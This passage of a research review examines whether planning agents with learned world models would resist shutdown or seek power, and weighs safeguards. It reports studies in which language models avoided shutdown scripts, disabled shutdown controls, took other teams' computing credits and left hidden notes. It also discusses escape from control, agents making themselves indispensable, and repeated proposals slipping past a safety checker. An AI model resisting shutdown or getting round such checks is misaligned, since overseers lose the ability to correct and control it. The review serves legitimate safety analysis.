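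A planner can also have an objective that doesn't depend on any future reward signal. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent scores every predicted future with the reward function it has now, even futures in which that function has changed. It would gain nothing by rewriting the function to return the maximum reward, because it would score the result with the current function. But the agent may have a reason to stop its designers from correcting the function, since a corrected agent would pursue something else.

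This principle doesn't protect the information that the reward function uses. The planners that Agrawal and colleagues studied try to make the predicted camera view match a picture of the goal. If a robot could hold a photograph of the goal in front of its camera, and its model accurately predicted the resulting view, doing so could score as well as doing the task. The objective wouldn't rule this out, although a short search would probably miss the plan and nobody has reported a planner doing it.

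In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen describes several ways to build advanced agents that avoid the problem. Myopic agents optimize only for near-term rewards, which removes most of the gain from testing. Risk-averse agents might not try the test. Designers could also train agents to imitate people, or to infer what people want from their behavior. Cohen and Hutter add that governments could consider banning agents that plan over long periods, with extensive computation, in environments that include people.

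Cohen and Hutter conclude that after gaining control of the camera, the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy could always make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. This assumes that the agent can gain that much power and would win. If it already expects 99.9% of the maximum reward, it should start such a contest only if its chance of losing everything is below 0.1%. With a 1% chance of defeat, leaving people alone would be the better plan, unless they were likely to interfere with the camera anyway.

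## How much protection does present incompetence give, and how long could it last?

A planner with a bad objective is less dangerous if most of its plans fail. According to the argument about power, this is our main protection today, and it won't last. But failed plans can do harm too, and inaccurate models may not be the main limit on what planners can do.

### Harm from false predictions

A planner can cause damage without seeking power. In Crosby and colleagues' simulations, a robot sometimes tipped over a wine bottle because its model predicted a grasp that didn't happen. The same mistake by a real robot could injure someone nearby.

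Office software carries similar risks. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so that an agent could compare several actions before taking one. They point out that a single mistake can corrupt a document and that the undo command has limits. If the model predicted that a deletion would remove one spreadsheet row when it would actually remove a hundred, an agent relying on that prediction might go ahead with it.

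*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes the harm a power-seeking agent could do from ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The agent would work against the people trying to stop it. A planner that exploits its model's errors is usually more like faulty machinery, which people can switch off and repair. Its failures are often easy to see, although some, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, could go unnoticed for months.

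Errors can also stop long plans from succeeding, since small mistakes about speed or contact can grow, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains, until the imagined future is physically impossible. Suppose that every step of a plan has to work, and that each one works or fails independently:

| Chance that each step works | 10-step plan | 100-step plan | 1,000-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
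| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that replans does better than the table suggests, so errors give more protection against plans that allow only one attempt. An elaborate escape from human control might be such a plan, since operators who caught the agent trying would probably switch it off. But compounding errors do almost nothing to prevent very short forms of resistance, such as ignoring a stop command, which takes a single step.

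Developers also have a commercial reason to fix exploitation of model errors, because it makes their products worse. But the fixes could add to the danger. Clark (2026) observes in *The Veto Variable* that two agents with the same goal can pose very different risks if only one of them is good at modelling its environment, including the people who control it.

### How far ahead planners can look

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far ahead world models could guide a simulated robot arm. At moments from expert demonstrations, they compared the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives. The model predicted five steps ahead for each set of actions, and the set's score was how close the prediction came to an image from later in the demonstration. They counted a model as reliable if the expert's actions beat at least 90 of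 the alternatives on average.

The models were reliable for targets five to ten steps away, while experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. On recordings from real robots, the reliable range was zero to five steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the range.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction exact. Success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so perfect predictions added only one percentage point. The problem was the score, which rewarded getting closer to the target immediately. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp an object, and a short prediction ends before that move improves the score.

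*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar gap. When a released world model predicted 75 steps ahead, its error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. But its planner looked only 25 steps ahead, even though the goals were 100 steps away.

Developers can help a planner reach more distant goals without making its world model more accurate. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner distant goals, it succeeded in 30% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and replanned. Predicting all the way to the goal raised the success rate to 47%, and using nearby subgoals from an expert raised it to 76%.

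A planner can also generate its own subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a second world model predicts the effects of whole chunks of movement, having learned from stretches of recording up to four seconds long. The planner first chooses a series of chunks that leads to the goal. The state predicted after the first chunk then becomes the target for an ordinary short-range planner. Given only a picture of the goal (and the arm's final position), a real robot arm succeeded this often:

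| Task | Short-range planner alone | With the second level |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The short-range model had the same design and training data in both cases. Someone who tested only the short-range planner might have concluded that it was far from being able to pick up a cup.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave each level its own representation of the world. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level planner used less computing power. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. On a block-pushing task, the three-level planner did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

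In the maze, the upper levels stopped representing the robot's legs but still represented its position, because position changes slowly enough to predict far ahead. Whether a machine is switched on also changes slowly, so an upper level might represent it well if the training data included shutdowns, though neither experiment tested this.

These are still short plans by human standards. *SCOUT* (2026), a robot planner for scenes with hidden objects, searches two actions ahead and stops after 12 actions. Step counts aren't directly comparable across systems, since one step may be a small movement in one system and a complete action in another.

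Games allow much longer tasks, but not necessarily longer searches. Dreamer 4 took more than 20,000 actions to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, but it followed a trained policy and didn't search. MuZero searches before each move, but Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained its model on sequences of five steps and used a learned value function to judge the positions where the search ended (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2020).

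### Computer use and the growth in task length

World models for computer use typically predict one step ahead, and rarely two. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tried up to three. Their agent uses one language model both to propose three actions and to judge which is best. They gave it a tutorial for each of 360 desktop tasks, then compared predictions of what would follow each action with real screenshots of what did follow. The success rates for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with up to 50 steps per task, were:

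| What the agent had | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial only | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Tutorial and predictions three steps ahead | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| Tutorial and real screenshots three steps ahead | 58.0% | 72.3% |

Even near-perfect foresight added only about one percentage point. Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge often failed to recognise progress or a finished task in the screenshots. But look-ahead helped when the agent had no tutorial, so a world model may be more useful with unfamiliar software.

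Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, found another obstacle in agents that operate phones. These agents are so confident that they tend to propose the same action repeatedly, which leaves the world model little to choose between. *WebWorld* (2026) also reports limited gains from look-ahead on websites and suggests that world models are more valuable for producing training data. That approach has had mixed results so far. In Xu and colleagues' tests, training on imagined phone sessions improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another.

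If developers mostly use world models this way, they will produce trained policies rather than planners. Turner's objection that a trained agent needn't pursue reward would then apply to many more systems, and anyone arguing from better world models would have to explain separately what those policies learn to pursue.

Language-model agents have progressed much faster. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

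METR's time-horizon trend is good evidence that incompetence is becoming a weaker safeguard for language-model agents on software tasks, but it doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans. A language model working on software can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it can complete a day's work without predicting the whole day in advance. It also has no separate world model for a planner to search or exploit, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that anyone has reduced exploitation of model errors. No comparable series exists for robot planners, and converting their steps into METR's hours would be meaningless.

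We can't predict from this evidence when planners with learned world models will overcome their present limits. But the robot results suggest that those limits could shift suddenly when someone changes how a planner scores plans or divides them into stages.

### Tests of shutdown avoidance

Knowing how far ahead an agent can plan isn't enough to tell whether it would resist shutdown. Researchers can test this cleanly in small reinforcement-learning environments, where they control the reward and every available action. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained agents to collect coins in grid worlds with a button that delays shutdown. Agents rewarded only for coins learned to prefer whichever episode length gave the most reward, so they delayed shutdown when the most valuable coins required it. Other agents received less reward for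 repeatedly choosing the same length, and they learned to vary the length while still collecting coins effectively.

These agents learned simple policies by trial and error, without a world model. The experiment shows that ordinary reward can teach an agent to delay shutdown and that a different reward can weaken its preference for delay. Learning to delay shutdown doesn't require anything like an intention to survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance.

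Most recent tests use language models. Thorstad examines one by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next one would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

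Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request problems, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that conflicting instructions caused much of the original behaviour, since a model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist replacement. The test still shows some competence, because the models could get around a shutdown script.

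### Does resistance depend on its usefulness?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to separate instrumental reasons from other causes. It tested ten language models on seven tasks in simulated workplaces, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking another team's computing credits, disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

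When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 trials. When the procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Emphasising that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut but it didn't help with the task, the models took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it did help.

This is some of the best evidence that usefulness affects such behaviour, as the instrumental argument predicts. But the models usually tried the official procedure first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term plans against users. In at least 69 cases the model had opened the relevant rules before taking the shortcut, so a lack of information doesn't explain most of the violations. The test shows that the models were willing to break a rule to complete a task, and the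 tools made this fairly easy.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven language models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

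Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check or a named operator. The non-compliance rates on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | With signature check | Without signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
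| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

An agent has good reason to doubt an unsigned request, because an attacker could have written it. When Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed only one. Much of the apparent resistance to unsigned shutdown requests may therefore be caution about who sent them.

Caution doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed the request. Some models' responses gave finishing or submitting their work as the reason. Kimi treated a warning about its remaining budget as a reason to hurry, even though the message contained an instruction to stop. These look like failures to prioritize a stop instruction over a task instruction, but the stated reasons may not be what caused the behavior.

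The test provides little evidence about competence, because a model could fail it just by continuing to work, and Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands the model proposed. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would pass. The models also had to pursue goals given in their instructions, so the results don't show how they would behave with harmful goals acquired in training.

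Earlier evidence has similar gaps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and concludes that they can't distinguish an instrumental motive from behaviour triggered by the scenario's design. One study put 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. Neither tested for gradual strategies such as hiding abilities or accumulating resources.

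None of these tests used a planner that searches a learned world model, so they can't show whether improving a planner's world model would change how it responds to a stop request. They do show that some agents will keep working after a stop request without needing a long plan, and that strong models can comply almost every time when the request is clear and verified.

### World models as a safeguard

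Some researchers want better world models because an agent with an accurate model could predict harm and prevent it. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *H-JEPA*, proposed one such design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and part of that cost is fixed so that training can't alter it. LeCun has since described "objective-driven" agents whose plans must also satisfy guardrails, such as not injuring anyone. A guardrail could require every plan to leave the off switch working, and a more accurate model would then help the agent reject plans that disable it.

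But the guardrail applies to predicted outcomes, so its protection depends on the model. Lobel and Parr's reasoning about accumulated error gives a limit. If the model error is δ, a plan that the model rates as perfectly safe for T steps can cause harm with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

| Model error δ | Greatest chance of harm over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% |
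| 0.00001 | 0.1% |

These are worst cases, but a planner that searches hard can find plans whose dangers the model misses. This is the main objection to LeCun's design. Pessimistic planning partly addresses it by having the agent treat a plan as violating a guardrail when it is unsure whether the plan does. Designers can also add wide safety margins and independent physical limits. None of these measures helps much when the model confidently predicts that a dangerous plan is safe.

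Guardrails are also harder to apply in a hierarchical planner, because its upper levels can lose details that a guardrail depends on. In Zhang and colleagues' maze, the upper levels lost information about the robot's legs. A guardrail about a hand near a blade would have to operate at a level that still represents the hand.

Clark argues that a ban on harming people wouldn't stop an agent from weakening human control, because the agent could make itself indispensable or influence the few people able to override it. On this view, guardrails would have to protect human control explicitly.

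*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes removing the agent's goals instead. Its "Scientist AI" has a world model that produces theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system doesn't choose actions in the world, but it could check another agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance were too high.

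A check on an agent's proposed actions needs reliable probabilities for harmful outcomes, which must reflect uncertainty where several theories fit the data, but it doesn't need exact predictions of everything else. Repeated attempts could still defeat the check. If it wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, independently each time, an agent that proposes 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With ten harmful proposals the chance is 1%, so limiting attempts and stopping the agent after several rejections would help.

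The main objection is that people could easily turn the question-answering system into an agent. They could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and ask again. Design alone can't prevent this, so the developers would have to control who uses the system and for what.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes checking an AI system with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof that it does, but the verifier could also prove that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

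The model here can be imprecise as long as it includes every dangerous outcome that could happen. Suppose that in the model a robot arm needs between 10 and 30 centimetres to stop, and a proof shows that the arm always stays more than 30 centimetres from people. If the true stopping distance is 22 centimetres, the proof still holds and the arm just keeps farther away than it needs to, but if the true distance is 35 centimetres, the arm could hit someone even though the proof has no errors.

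Critics object that nobody can write a model of human society that includes every important danger. That seems right for an agent with broad access to people and institutions, and proof techniques can't solve this problem. The proposal is more convincing for narrow systems, such as a robot in a fenced area, where engineers can measure the relevant physics and restrict what the system can affect. They can also monitor the system and switch to a simple backup controller when an observation falls outside the range the model allows.

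All three approaches need a model that is accurate, or at least suitably cautious, about actions that would undermine human control if they are to protect that control. Data about such actions would improve these safeguards. But a planner without them could use a model trained on the same data to resist shutdown, so developers would need to control which systems use the improved model.
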